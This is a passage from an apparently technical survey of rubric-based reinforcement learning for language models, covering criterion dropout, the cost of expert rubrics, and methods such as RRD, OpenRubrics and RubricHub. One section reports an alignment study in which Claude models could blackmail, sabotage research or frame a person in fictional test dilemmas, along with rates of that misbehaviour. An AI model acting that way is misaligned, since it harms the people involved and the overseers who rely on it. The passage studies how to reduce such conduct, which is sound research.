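|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Hiding 60 per cent of the criteria was too much and lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's medical score to 27.7. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the responses led to an even lower score of 27.0.

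Dropout slows the decline more than it raises the peak. The 8-billion-parameter model's best medical score was 31.2 without dropout and 31.5 with dropout hiding half the criteria. Its best science scores were 67.5 and 69.8, both far above the late averages. A developer who could tell when to stop would gain more by stopping at the peak than by continuing to train with dropout.

The medical gains may also be due to chance. Yang and colleagues ran almost every setting once, but they repeated the 4-billion-parameter medical run with half the criteria hidden. The first run scored 26.2 and the second 23.1, which is about the same as the run with no criteria hidden. The science gains at 8 billion parameters are larger (6.4 and 7.0 points), but they also come from single runs.

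Rubrics often repeat the same requirement, which weakens dropout. If three criteria require a clear structure and each has a 50 per cent chance of being left out, all three are left out only 12.5 per cent of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried grouping criteria with similar wording and leaving out each group as a unit. This added 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science for the largest model.

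The improvement seems to come from fewer checking errors. With half the criteria hidden, the share of criteria that the training judge credited and the reference judge rejected fell from 40.4 to 37.2 per cent in medicine and from 37.3 to 29.5 per cent in science. But the reference judge also worked from rubrics, so its scores can't show whether dropout helps with faults that the rubrics don't cover.

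## Is the supply of good criteria what limits training at scale?

Rubrics that omit important faults can make a model's answers worse, so better criteria should help. Shen and colleagues make the stronger, untested claim that producing labels with sufficiently varied and robust criteria is "a key scaling bottleneck".

A developer with more money for this kind of training could buy better criteria, a more accurate judge, more judge calls or more prompts. Criteria limit training at large scale if money spent on them improves the policy more than the same money spent on anything else.

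The supply of good criteria limits training at scale only if developers need many new criteria and have trouble getting them. They would need few if one list could serve every prompt, if old criteria stayed useful as the policy improved, or if variety didn't matter, because they could then reuse the criteria they already have. New criteria would be easy to get if models wrote them as well as people do, or if experts were cheap.

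### Could one list serve every task?

Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024), in *CARMO*, prove a theorem about fixed lists. Suppose a list has n criteria, c₁ to cₙ, and a reward model adds them up using weights α₁ to αₙ and a constant b:

R̂ = α₁c₁ + … + αₙcₙ + b

Let R be the true quality of a response, and let R̂ be the weighted sum of its scores on a finite list of criteria. For any such list, there is some R that has zero correlation with R̂ whatever the weights. In that case, the best the reward model can do is give every response the same score.

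For example, suppose half of all questions about atrial fibrillation come from patients and half from cardiologists. Patients need plain language and cardiologists need technical language. The list has two items, and the four cases are equally common:

| Case | Avoids technical terms | Reader is a patient | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer to a patient | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Technical answer to a patient | 0 | 1 | 0 |
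| Plain answer to a cardiologist | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Technical answer to a cardiologist | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Plain and technical answers both have an average quality of 0.5, and the average is also 0.5 for each kind of reader. So no weighted sum of the two items predicts quality better than a constant guess of 0.5.

The general proof uses the same idea. Weighted sums of n criteria and a constant can produce at most n + 1 independent patterns of scores. If there are more than n + 1 kinds of response, some pattern of quality is uncorrelated with every such weighted sum.

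The theorem shows that a failure is possible, but not that it is likely. The R for which a list fails may be a measure of quality that nobody cares about. The result also covers only weighted sums, whereas a judge that reads the whole rubric and gives one score can let one criterion depend on another. In the example, a single better-worded criterion, "uses terms the reader will know", predicts quality perfectly. It could stay on a fixed list for every medical prompt, although the judge would have to work out who the reader is.

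The theorem also cannot show that criteria written for each prompt are better, because those lists are finite too and each one misses some measure of quality. Gupta and colleagues say their theorems give insight into how fixed criteria can fail and do not refute how well such criteria perform in practice. Chen and colleagues read more into the result in their survey. They write that the probability that a fixed rubric matches true quality approaches zero as tasks become more diverse, however carefully the rubric is designed, but the theorem contains no such probability.

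The experimental evidence for tailored criteria is better. Gunjal and colleagues found that a generic list produced a worse policy than rubrics written for each prompt, and Gupta and colleagues report that having a model write criteria for each request before scoring improved results on RewardBench by 2.1 per cent. But Bai and colleagues trained a harmless assistant with about ten principles, so a short general list can work well when the judge interprets it sensibly.

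### Do criteria wear out?

If all sixteen explanations of atrial fibrillation that a policy writes mention stroke, the criterion about stroke no longer affects training, because it gives them all the same score. It used to separate poor responses from acceptable ones, but the policy has stopped writing the poor ones. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that this loss matters because mistakes in ranking the best responses do the most damage.

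Their argument starts from the policy that maximises reward with a KL penalty, which favours each response by a factor of e^(r/β). Rank the starting policy's responses by true quality, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and let the reward be another ranking of the same responses, possibly a wrong one. If g(v) is the true quality of the response at position v in the reward's ranking, the trained policy's average quality is

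∫₀¹ g(v) e^(v/β) dv / (β(e^(1/β) − 1))

This average is also the trained policy's win rate against the starting policy. The KL divergence depends only on β, so the formula compares rewards at the same distance from the starting policy. With β = 0.02, more than 99 per cent of the trained policy's responses come from the tenth that the reward ranks highest. The formula then gives these results:

| Error in the reward's ranking | Win rate against the starting policy, per cent |
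|---|---|
| None | 98 |
| The worst 90 per cent of responses are in reverse order | 97 |
| The best 10 per cent are in reverse order | 92 |
| The best 40 per cent are in reverse order | 62 |

A reward that ranks the bottom nine-tenths of responses backwards can do less harm than one that ranks only the top tenth backwards. But the starting policy rarely produces responses in its own top tenth, so there are few examples from which to learn what makes them better.

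Zhang and colleagues' remedy was to borrow strong responses from other models. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt, then compared two responses and added or sharpened criteria to tell them apart. In one medical case, two strong responses tied until it added a criterion requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one of them met. The researchers varied the quality of the responses, using Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for "good" pairs and Gemini 2.5 Pro for "great" ones. For the most diverse version, they drew on several strong models. They then trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on each set of rubrics, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The first three columns give win rates against Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model:

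| Rubrics | General, per cent | Health, per cent | Finance, per cent | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 31.3 | 21.7 | 37.2 | 30.0 |
| Refined with one good pair | 33.5 | 22.4 | 39.1 | 29.1 |
| Refined with one great pair | 36.8 | 26.5 | 42.2 | 31.6 |
| Refined with four great pairs | 38.7 | 31.4 | 48.9 | 33.5 |
| Refined with four great, diverse pairs | 39.7 | 34.4 | 49.6 | 35.1 |

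Policies trained on the weaker rubrics also peaked early and declined quickly, while those trained on the most refined rubrics held their gains for much longer. On the general and health prompts, imitating Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses worked better than training on the weakest rubrics.

A separate test supports the idea that criteria are worse at telling strong responses apart. The unrefined rubrics picked the response that GPT-4.1 preferred in 66.2 per cent of pairs from the weak starting model, but in only 40.3 per cent of pairs from Qwen3-8B. The second figure is below 50 per cent because the researchers counted ties as errors. The best refined rubrics reached 49.2 per cent on the Qwen3-8B pairs.

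GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged which responses won, which may have inflated the win rates. Zhang and colleagues did this deliberately, treating GPT-4.1's preferences as the ground truth, as Gao and colleagues had done with their large reward model. The HealthBench gain is stronger evidence because physicians wrote that benchmark's criteria.

The experiment is close to a direct test of whether criteria matter, since only the rubrics changed while the prompts, judge and policy stayed the same. But it also weakens the claim that good criteria are hard to produce, because the researchers improved their rubrics with a few strong responses per prompt and some extra language model calls, without paying any experts. This method works as long as stronger models are available, which the developer of the strongest model cannot count on.

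### Do people write better criteria than models?

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference on 1,147 pairs of responses with known human preferences. Two annotators independently wrote criteria for each request without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer kept those they agreed on. Most of the rubrics had four to six criteria. Judges then picked the better response using no rubric, a rubric they had written themselves, or the human one.

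| Judge | No rubric, per cent correct | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 27 points higher with the human rubrics than with its own, and the gap was similar for the other judges. More computing did not close the gap. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0 to 46.8 per cent when it sampled 32 rubrics instead of four, and repeated rounds of refinement didn't help either. But Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4 per cent with two criteria drawn at random from each human rubric, far better than with its own full list.

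In one case, a user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the response to ask for the rate. The model's rubric checked the calculation instead, so the judge preferred a response that had made up a rate of 3 per cent.

These pairs are much harder than ordinary ones because the researchers kept only those that met at least one condition for difficulty. For example, the worse response might be at least one and a half times as long as the better one, have neater formatting, or sound more confident. That is why two of the judges did worse than chance when they had no rubric. The size of the gap is therefore weak evidence of how much human criteria would help on a typical prompt.

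The count of bad criteria is also too high, because it includes sound criteria that the annotators left out. Zhang and colleagues called a model's criterion a hallucination if it matched nothing in the human rubric, and 54 to 76 per cent of the criteria from five methods were hallucinations by this definition. If a model writes fifteen criteria and exactly five of them match the five in the human rubric, one each, the other ten count as hallucinations even if they are sound. The missing criteria are better evidence of a problem. The best method found only 54 per cent of the human criteria, even though it started from categories that people had written.

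Bad criteria can be worse than none. Shen and colleagues found that GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 55.6 to 42.9 per cent when it used rubrics it had written from the prompt alone. Their method of refining rubrics more than reversed the loss.

The difference between human and model criteria looks much smaller in training. In Gunjal and colleagues' test on HealthBench, physicians' rubrics beat a model's by less than three points, and rubrics that a model wrote with a reference answer did slightly better than the physicians'. So models may mainly lack knowledge of what a good answer contains, rather than skill in writing criteria. If so, a developer would still need to pay experts, but could ask them for answers instead of rubrics.

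### What do expert criteria cost?

According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote HealthBench's criteria. They produced about 185 criteria each, enough for 19 conversations. At that rate, rubrics for 20,000 training prompts would take more than a thousand physicians. Chen and colleagues list similar efforts in other professions. For PRBench, 182 legal and financial professionals wrote 19,356 criteria. For ProfBench, 38 experts wrote 7,347 and were not allowed any help from language models.

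These are all tests, which a developer can reuse for years. Training needs far more criteria, and a large industry now supplies them. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", follows a writer hired by Mercor, which sells training data. She and several hundred others wrote requests for a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and an exhaustive list of what made that answer ideal. Each task took hours. According to the feature, AI companies have paid billions of dollars for criteria like these.

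Fortune (2026) reported that Mercor's website gives an average rate of $86 an hour and total payments to experts of about $2 million a day. Rare specialists earn much more, as the title of Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) indicates. If a request with its answer and rubric takes three hours at the average rate, it costs $258, and 20,000 of them cost about $5.2 million. A university group couldn't afford that, but it is less than Mercor pays its experts in three days. Checking and rewriting would add to the cost, as would replacing criteria that stop being useful.

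High spending shows that developers value expert work, but not that they can't get enough of it. Hornstein and Weinberg report in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* that Handshake, a competitor of Mercor, increased its annualised revenue from AI training from $550 million to nearly $1 billion. Higher revenue could come from more work or from higher prices, and only sharply rising prices would suggest a shortage. The writer in the Chinese feature was left without work when Mercor's client paused her project two days after she started and then cancelled it. Experts in narrow fields may be scarce, but people able to write criteria for everyday requests don't seem to be.

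### Does variety matter?

The best evidence that variety matters comes from a different kind of training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to stop Claude models from misbehaving in a test made up of fictional dilemmas, where a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 was first trained on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant did the right thing, but its rate of misbehaviour on the test fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. Training on responses that also included ethical reasoning lowered the rate to about 3 per cent, and training on nearly three times as much of this data lowered it to about 1 per cent. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits.

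A much smaller dataset, in which users faced the dilemmas and the assistant advised them, worked as well on the test and did best in the audits. It had 3 million tokens, while the largest set of test-like cases had 85 million.

This was mostly supervised training on written responses, with no rubrics, so it is only indirect evidence about criteria. But it does show that training on responses that meet a criterion can teach a model very little. All 10,000 responses in the first dataset met the obvious criterion of not misbehaving.

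Some results are evidence against the need for new criteria. The most important step in making the advice dataset was having Claude rewrite each response to fit the relevant section of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent instead of about 1 per cent. So a single document, with the relevant section applied to each response, supplied the standards for a wide range of cases.

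In a reinforcement learning experiment, Kutasov and colleagues kept the users' requests the same but added unused tools and more varied instructions, and the model improved slightly faster on the dilemmas. The added variety was in the situations, which suggests that varied prompts may matter as much as varied criteria. But variety may also favour reward-seeking, if van der Weij and colleagues' framework is right.

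### What else could be the limit?

The judge's accuracy is another possible limit. Even with human rubrics, the best judge in *RubricBench* was wrong on about 15 per cent of pairs. Some of these pairs may have no clear winner, but in others the judge had the right criteria and did not follow them. In one case, the judge noted that a response lacked the complete replacement code the user needed, but chose that response anyway for its better explanation. More criteria would not have fixed this error. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained a better medical policy by using a stronger judge with the same rubrics.

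Another rival is the cost of running the judge. Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, tested what happens without one. Their policy writes one response to a prompt without seeing the rubric. A frozen copy of the original model, with the rubric in its prompt, then computes what it would have written next at each point in that response. Training reduces

loss = average over tokens of D(policy's probabilities without the rubric, frozen copy's probabilities with it)

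where D is a version of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure that is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. If the rubric asks for the risk of stroke, the copy will give a higher probability to words that lead there, and the policy learns to do the same. The method turns much the same comparison that Mahmoud and colleagues proposed as a warning sign into a training target.

Rezaei and colleagues compared their method with GRPO on four small models, using GPT-4o-mini as the GRPO judge and GPT-5.4 to grade the results. On average across the models and two tests per subject, their method gained 6.1 points in medicine and 4.9 in science, while GRPO gained 5.9 and 4.5. Most settings had only one run, so these differences are too small to favour either method. Their method saved many judge calls, because GRPO needed 80 per prompt, or about 1.0 million for medicine and 1.6 million for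 science.

The policy trained without a judge also made fewer false claims than the one trained with GRPO. In an automated check of one medical run, GRPO raised the number of claims per response from 15.8 to 38.4 and the false share from 30.5 to 45.1 per cent, so false claims rose from about five per response to about seventeen. The policy trained without a judge ended with about nine.

A better judge can still be worth using. GRPO with gpt-oss-120b as the judge scored 39.2 per cent on the science rubrics, compared with 35.9 per cent for the method without a judge, though the two were level in medicine.

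Training still requires criteria after the judge is removed, so if judge calls were the limit before, criteria could become the limit. Whether criteria cost more than judge calls depends mainly on who writes the rubrics. At a cent per call, 80 judge calls per prompt cost 80 cents. An expert's rubric at $258 costs over 300 times as much, while a model may need only a call or two to write one.

The same experiments suggest that training makes poor use of existing criteria. As in Mahmoud and colleagues' tests, models met far more of a rubric when it was in the prompt, but training without a judge recovered on average only about 20 per cent of that gain in medicine and 11 per cent in science. Some of the rest may be impossible to recover, because a rubric can contain facts that the policy lacks and couldn't learn from other prompts. But a better way of learning from existing rubrics might achieve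 as much as supplying more of them.

The last alternative is that training is limited by the supply of prompts, including tasks with mechanical checks. A criterion is useless without a task to apply it to, so a shortage of realistic tasks could easily look like a shortage of criteria. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* finds that 29 public benchmarks cover 924 of 18,797 work tasks, or about 5 per cent. Mercor sells data that would fill such gaps, so it has a commercial interest in this finding. The map also leaves out the private data developers train on, so it shows that public tests omit most kinds of work but not that developers are short of prompts.

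### How could an experiment tell these limits apart?

Four published comparisons each changed one ingredient and measured the result on HealthBench:

| Change | Source | Score before and after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Rubrics refined with strong responses, instead of written from the prompt alone | *Chasing the Tail* | 30.0 to 35.1 |
| Physicians' rubrics, instead of a model's written without a reference answer | Gunjal and colleagues | 32.0 to 34.8 |
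| A stronger judge | Mahmoud and colleagues | 27.7 to 31.6 |
| No judge, instead of GPT-4o-mini | Rezaei and colleagues | 32.9 to 30.1 |

The studies used different policies, graders and stopping points, so the sizes of these changes are only roughly comparable. Improving the criteria and improving the judge each seem to add a few points. None of the studies varied the number of prompts along with the other factors, so they can't show which matters most as training grows.

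An experiment to test whether the supply of good criteria limits training could start from HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, which come with physicians' rubrics. Researchers would train the same policy on 250, 1,000 and 4,000 of them. At each size, they would vary the rubrics (written by physicians or by a model), the judge (weak or strong) and the number of responses per prompt (four or sixteen). Each of the 24 combinations would need several runs because single runs vary so much. Physicians would then compare the policies' answers to the remaining prompts without seeing any rubric, since a rubric-based test would favour policies trained on similar rubrics.

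If criteria are the limit at scale, the advantage of the physicians' rubrics should grow with the number of prompts, and a stronger judge should not make up for the weaker rubrics written by a model. If the judge's accuracy is the limit, a stronger judge should help more as training grows, regardless of who wrote the criteria. If judge computing is the limit, using sixteen responses instead of four should produce a large gain. If prompts are the limit, every version should improve with more of them, and the choice of rubric or judge should matter much less. Dividing each gain by its cost would then show where additional money would help most. Even 4,000 prompts is small by the standards of a large developer, so the trend across the three sizes would matter more than the result at any one size.

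## Can models write the criteria themselves?

Experts' criteria are expensive, so researchers mostly have language models write the rubrics for training. But if the same model writes the criteria, checks the responses and learns from the result, its mistakes can go uncorrected. For example, suppose a model has wrongly learned that a patient with atrial fibrillation can stop taking her blood thinner once her pulse feels normal. It won't write a criterion against this advice or mark it down, so training won't correct the error. Using a second model as the judge may not help, because different judges' errors are correlated. A method for writing criteria can correct such mistakes only if it brings in information that the model didn't already have.

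### Splitting the easy criteria

Shen and colleagues propose Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD), which builds a separate rubric for each prompt. It starts with eight sample responses, four each from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the main experiments. A language model uses them to propose an initial list of criteria. If more than two of the eight responses meet a criterion, RRD treats it as too coarse and has the model write two narrower ones.

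For the patient with atrial fibrillation, six of the eight explanations might mention stroke. The model could then propose "explains that blood can pool in the heart and clot" and "explains that a blood thinner lowers the risk". RRD drops a new criterion if it favours responses from Llama 3 8B, a weak model, over those from GPT-4o. It also drops criteria that largely repeat or contradict existing ones. The process stops once RRD has rejected 15 proposals. On JudgeBench, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20 within three rounds. Finally, RRD adjusts the weights so that a group of similar criteria doesn't dominate the total.

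### How much can extra criteria help?

Shen and colleagues justify these steps with a bound on the judge's error. Treat each criterion as a vote of +1 or −1 on which of two responses is better. The criterion's edge is its average vote when +1 is the right answer, so a criterion that is right 65 per cent of the time has an edge of 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.3. If w lists the weights, μ the edges, and Σ the variances and covariances of the errors in the votes, then

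P(wrong verdict) ≤ exp(−(w·μ)² / (2wᵀΣw))

The bound falls as the ratio (w·μ)²/(wᵀΣw) rises. Splitting criteria should increase the total edge, w·μ, and dropping misaligned criteria removes negative edges from it. Removing repeated criteria and adjusting the weights limit the variance, wᵀΣw.

Suppose three criteria have equal weights, each with an edge of 0.3 and a variance of 1. If their errors are independent, the ratio of the squared total edge to the variance of the total is 0.9²/3 = 0.27. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.8, the variance of the total rises from 3 to 7.8 and the ratio falls to 0.10.

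The bound is very loose. In these two cases it guarantees only that the judge is wrong less than 87 or 95 per cent of the time, while a coin toss would be wrong 50 per cent. If the errors were normally distributed, the true rates would be about 30 and 37 per cent. The bound drops below 50 per cent only with at least 16 independent criteria of this quality. With a correlation of 0.8 the bound never drops that low, and the true error rate would stay near 37 per cent however many criteria the model added. The formula gives a good reason to avoid repetitive rubrics, but it is almost no help in estimating how accurate a particular judge will be.

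Nobody knows the true edges, so RRD can't choose the weights that maximise the ratio. Instead, it makes them proportional to Σ^(−1/2)**1**, where **1** is a list of ones, which gives less weight to criteria that rise and fall together. Suppose two criteria about stroke have a correlation of 0.8, and a third, about plain language, is independent of them. The weights are then about 0.75, 0.75 and 1. If each criterion has an edge of 0.3, these weights give a ratio of 0.186, compared with 0.176 for equal weights and 0.190 for the best possible weights. If all the criteria are equally correlated, the formula gives them equal weights.

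This weighting suits rubrics in which no criterion matters much more than the rest. A medical rubric often has one that does, such as not telling the patient to stop her blood thinner. Also, a covariance matrix for 20 criteria can't be inverted if it comes from only eight responses, so the method then needs more responses or an adjusted matrix.

### Better verdicts, with a better model's help

Shen and colleagues tested the rubrics on 350 JudgeBench pairs and on PPE, a set of about 10,200 human preferences between chatbot responses. In each test, one model both wrote the criteria and judged the pairs.

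| Criteria | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| Written with sample responses | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| RRD, equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 | 61.1 | 68.2 |
| RRD, weights adjusted for correlation | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

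The full method raised GPT-4o's score on JudgeBench from 42.9 per cent with naive rubrics to 73.3 per cent. Letting the model read sample responses before it wrote the criteria accounted for 24 of those 30 points. Splitting and filtering added about three points, and so did the weights. JudgeBench has only 350 pairs, which gives each score a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the larger PPE test is a better guide to the effects of the later steps. Splitting and filtering added 6.5 points on PPE, and the weights added 2.5.

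Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the sample responses. When GPT-4o wrote all of them, its accuracy on JudgeBench was 62.3 per cent, 11 points lower than when Gemini 2.5 Pro contributed. So most of RRD's improvement over judging without a rubric depended on another strong model's answers. JudgeBench's questions have right answers, and a criterion can contain an answer that the judge wouldn't have found alone. The instructions forbid criteria that answer the question directly, but they also recommend criteria that state the relevant fact, for example that Canada's capital is Ottawa. In a published example about malicious prosecution, one of the final criteria closely matches one of the ten multiple-choice options.

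Naive rubrics scored 42.9 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, but this may overstate the harm they do. Under the scoring rule, a response wins only if its total is higher, so two responses that meet the same criteria tie. If ties count as errors, ties alone would lower the accuracy of short rubrics. Longer rubrics with uneven weights seldom produce ties, which could explain part of RRD's gain.

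*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an outside test in which Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote the criteria and GPT-4.1-mini checked them on nine sets of response pairs, with half credit for ties. Naive rubrics scored above 50 per cent on every set and averaged 70.1, while RRD with equal weights averaged 72.1. RRD gained 14 points on reasoning and 11 on knowledge, but lost 9 on safety and 4 on chat. Finer criteria apparently help when the better response contains more correct content, and can hurt when the better response is more restrained.

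### What happened in training?

Shen and colleagues then trained two small models on 4,000 real chatbot requests. GPT-4o wrote the rubrics and gpt-oss-120b checked the responses. With RRD's rubrics, the reward rose by up to 160 per cent for Qwen3-4B and 60 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. With simpler rubrics, including those of *Chasing the Tail*, it rose by 10 to 20 per cent.

These percentages can't be compared, because each rubric has its own scale. A policy that starts by meeting 25 per cent of a hard rubric can improve by 160 per cent and still meet only 65 per cent of it. One that starts at 80 per cent on an easy rubric can improve by at most 25 per cent. RRD splits the criteria that most responses meet, which almost guarantees a low starting score and so makes a large percentage improvement possible.

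Tests with separate criteria allow a fairer comparison:

| Training reward | Qwen3-4B, BiGGen Bench | Qwen3-4B, HealthBench Hard | Llama-3.1-8B, BiGGen Bench | Llama-3.1-8B, HealthBench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9 | 55.9 | 67.0 | 37.1 |
| Judge without criteria | 78.5 | 57.0 | 66.3 | 44.1 |
| Criteria written with sample responses | 79.2 | 59.3 | 66.9 | 47.2 |
| RRD, adjusted weights | 82.8 | 61.7 | 71.1 | 49.3 |

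RRD scored highest in every column, but it beat simpler criteria by only two to four points. Both benchmarks also use written criteria for grading, so neither measures whether people would prefer the answers.

The filter for misaligned criteria is another weak point, because it assumes that GPT-4o's response is better than Llama 3 8B's. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail when people prefer caution, brevity or honest uncertainty. In such cases, they recommend turning the filter off or checking against several strong models.

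One of their own examples shows how far a rubric can drift from the request. A user asked for a sales email "as short as possible". The first draft of the rubric had seven criteria, including a limit of 100 words. The final version had 30, and only one was about brevity. The rest included rewards for an analogy, a case study, statistics, a list of technical tools and a free audit. Two rewarded better search rankings, a repeat that the check for duplicates should have caught. An email that met most of these criteria would be a poor answer to the request.

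The splitting rule may encourage this. If all eight responses meet the word limit, the limit doesn't distinguish between them, so RRD treats it as too coarse. But a requirement can be essential even when every sample meets it, particularly if the policy in training is weaker than the models that wrote the samples.

### Learning from preferences

A preference label can give a criteria writer new information by showing which response won. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows a language model a preferred and a rejected response and asks for criteria that explain the difference. The model writes "hard rules" for explicit requirements, such as a word limit, and "principles" for general qualities, such as sound reasoning. It then judges the pair using its new rubric, and the example stays in the dataset only if the verdict matches the label.

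This check is weak with only one pair, since a useless rubric would pass about half the time. The model also knew which response had won when it wrote the criteria, so its criteria could pass by describing incidental features of the winner.

Liu and colleagues used the dataset to train one copy of Qwen3-8B to write criteria from the prompt alone and another to judge responses against them. Across ten tests, the two together picked the better response 70.1 per cent of the time on average. The untrained model scored 57.7 per cent when it did both jobs, and the best existing judge of similar size scored 61.7 per cent.

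The method's value depends on the source of the labels, which was often another model. For UltraFeedback, the researchers used the responses that GPT-4 scored highest and lowest. For science and medicine, reward models ranked the responses. Some of the resulting criteria therefore describe the preferences of earlier judges, including any bias toward length. The instruction-following labels are more reliable because programs checked which responses satisfied the constraints.

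### Several models and harder criteria

The Chinese carmaker Li Auto took a different approach to build *RubricHub*, a collection of about 110,000 prompts with rubrics (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). A model first writes criteria using a sample response and a set of general principles. Li Auto then merges drafts from several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, so that criteria missing from one draft can come from another. Finally, a model examines two of the best responses and adds harder criteria meant to separate excellent answers from exceptional ones. Medical and writing prompts end up with more than 30 criteria on average.

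They tested each step by training Qwen3-14B-Base on the medical prompts:

| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.8 | 50.3 |
| Written directly by GPT-5.1 | 60.9 | 71.7 |
| With principles and a sample response | 63.8 | 74.1 |
| Merged from several models | 65.0 | 75.6 |
| With harder criteria added | 66.2 | 79.5 |

Every step raised the HealthBench score, but GPT-5.1's plain rubrics accounted for 38 of the 43 points gained. The three refinements together added 5.3 points. Replacing a weak 7-billion-parameter judge with gpt-oss-120b, while keeping the full rubrics, added 5.9.

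After an extra stage of imitating GPT-5.1's best responses, the model reached 69.3 on HealthBench, above the 67.2 reported for GPT-5. That score warrants caution, because when Mahmoud and colleagues also trained a model on RubricHub's medical rubrics, judges without a rubric preferred the untrained version. Li and colleagues may have contributed to that problem by leaving out criteria that subtract points for mistakes. They did so because including these criteria lowered the HealthBench score from 66.2 to 63.2, a drop they blame on the judge being less accurate on negative criteria. If they are right, an unreliable judge can lead developers to choose rubrics that reward content and ignore faults.

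### Starting from documents or experts

Documents can contain facts that none of the models involved know. *ARES* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to turn web pages and other documents into questions, each with a reference answer and a weighted rubric. The model wrote all three together from the viewpoint of a likely reader, such as a doctor, a student or a family caregiver, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked the results. This produced 101,847 questions and about 1.1 million criteria, 291,116 of which penalise faults.

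They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the same questions with four different rewards to isolate the effect of the criteria. The last column below is the average recalculated without IFEval, the instruction-following test.

| Reward | HealthBench | WritingBench | IFEval | Average of seven tests | Average without IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without criteria | 44.4 | 38.8 | 34.2 | 49.5 | 52.1 |
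| The same general criteria for every question | 46.0 | 39.2 | 45.7 | 51.8 | 52.8 |
| Similarity to the reference answer | 50.1 | 37.1 | 10.5 | 46.3 | 52.2 |
| ARES's criteria for each question | 41.5 | 38.2 | 54.9 | 52.7 | 52.3 |

ARES had the best average, but without IFEval, a short list of general criteria did slightly better. On HealthBench, where knowledge from documents ought to help most, ARES's criteria did worst of the four and the reference answers did best. The documents supplied useful information, but the rubrics seem to have conveyed less of it than the answers did. Gunjal and colleagues found the opposite in their medical experiment, so the result may depend on how well the model turns an answer into criteria.

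Experts can also supply information without writing a rubric for every prompt. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the investment company Vanguard asked experts to grade about 100 rewritten search queries and explain their grades. They distilled the explanations into four criteria, such as keeping the user's intent and preserving names and numbers, and combined these with a mechanical measure of whether the search found the answer. Training a small model on the combined reward improved its search results by up to about 6 per cent compared with training on a simple pass or fail. Four criteria were enough because rewriting a query, unlike answering patients' questions, always calls for much the same qualities.

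### Changing the criteria during training

Whoever writes a rubric before training can't anticipate everything the policy will learn to do. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, a 2025 paper from Scale AI, describes a method that adds criteria during training. A language model compares a response from the current policy with one from a reference policy and writes criteria for differences that the existing rubric misses. The policy's latest behaviour supplies new information, but a model still decides which differences matter. The paper reports gains of up to 8 per cent over training with fixed rubrics.

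*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reprints scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained with this method. Its AlpacaEval win rate is 55.0 per cent, compared with 33.5 for the starting model. After a correction for length, the trained model's win rate falls to 30.4 per cent, below the starting model's 36.2. The starting model's scores come from a different paper, so the comparison is rough, but much of the apparent gain may come from longer answers. A model that tends to overrate long answers can keep adding criteria that reward length.

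DR Tulu, an 8-billion-parameter open model released in 2025, uses web searches to bring in outside information. It learns to write long research reports using rubrics that change during training. The first rubrics are based on search results, and a language model adds criteria after reading DR Tulu's current reports. Training keeps the criteria that best distinguish those reports from one another. In the main experiment, the finished model beat earlier open research systems on four tests of long answers and matched or exceeded some commercial ones.

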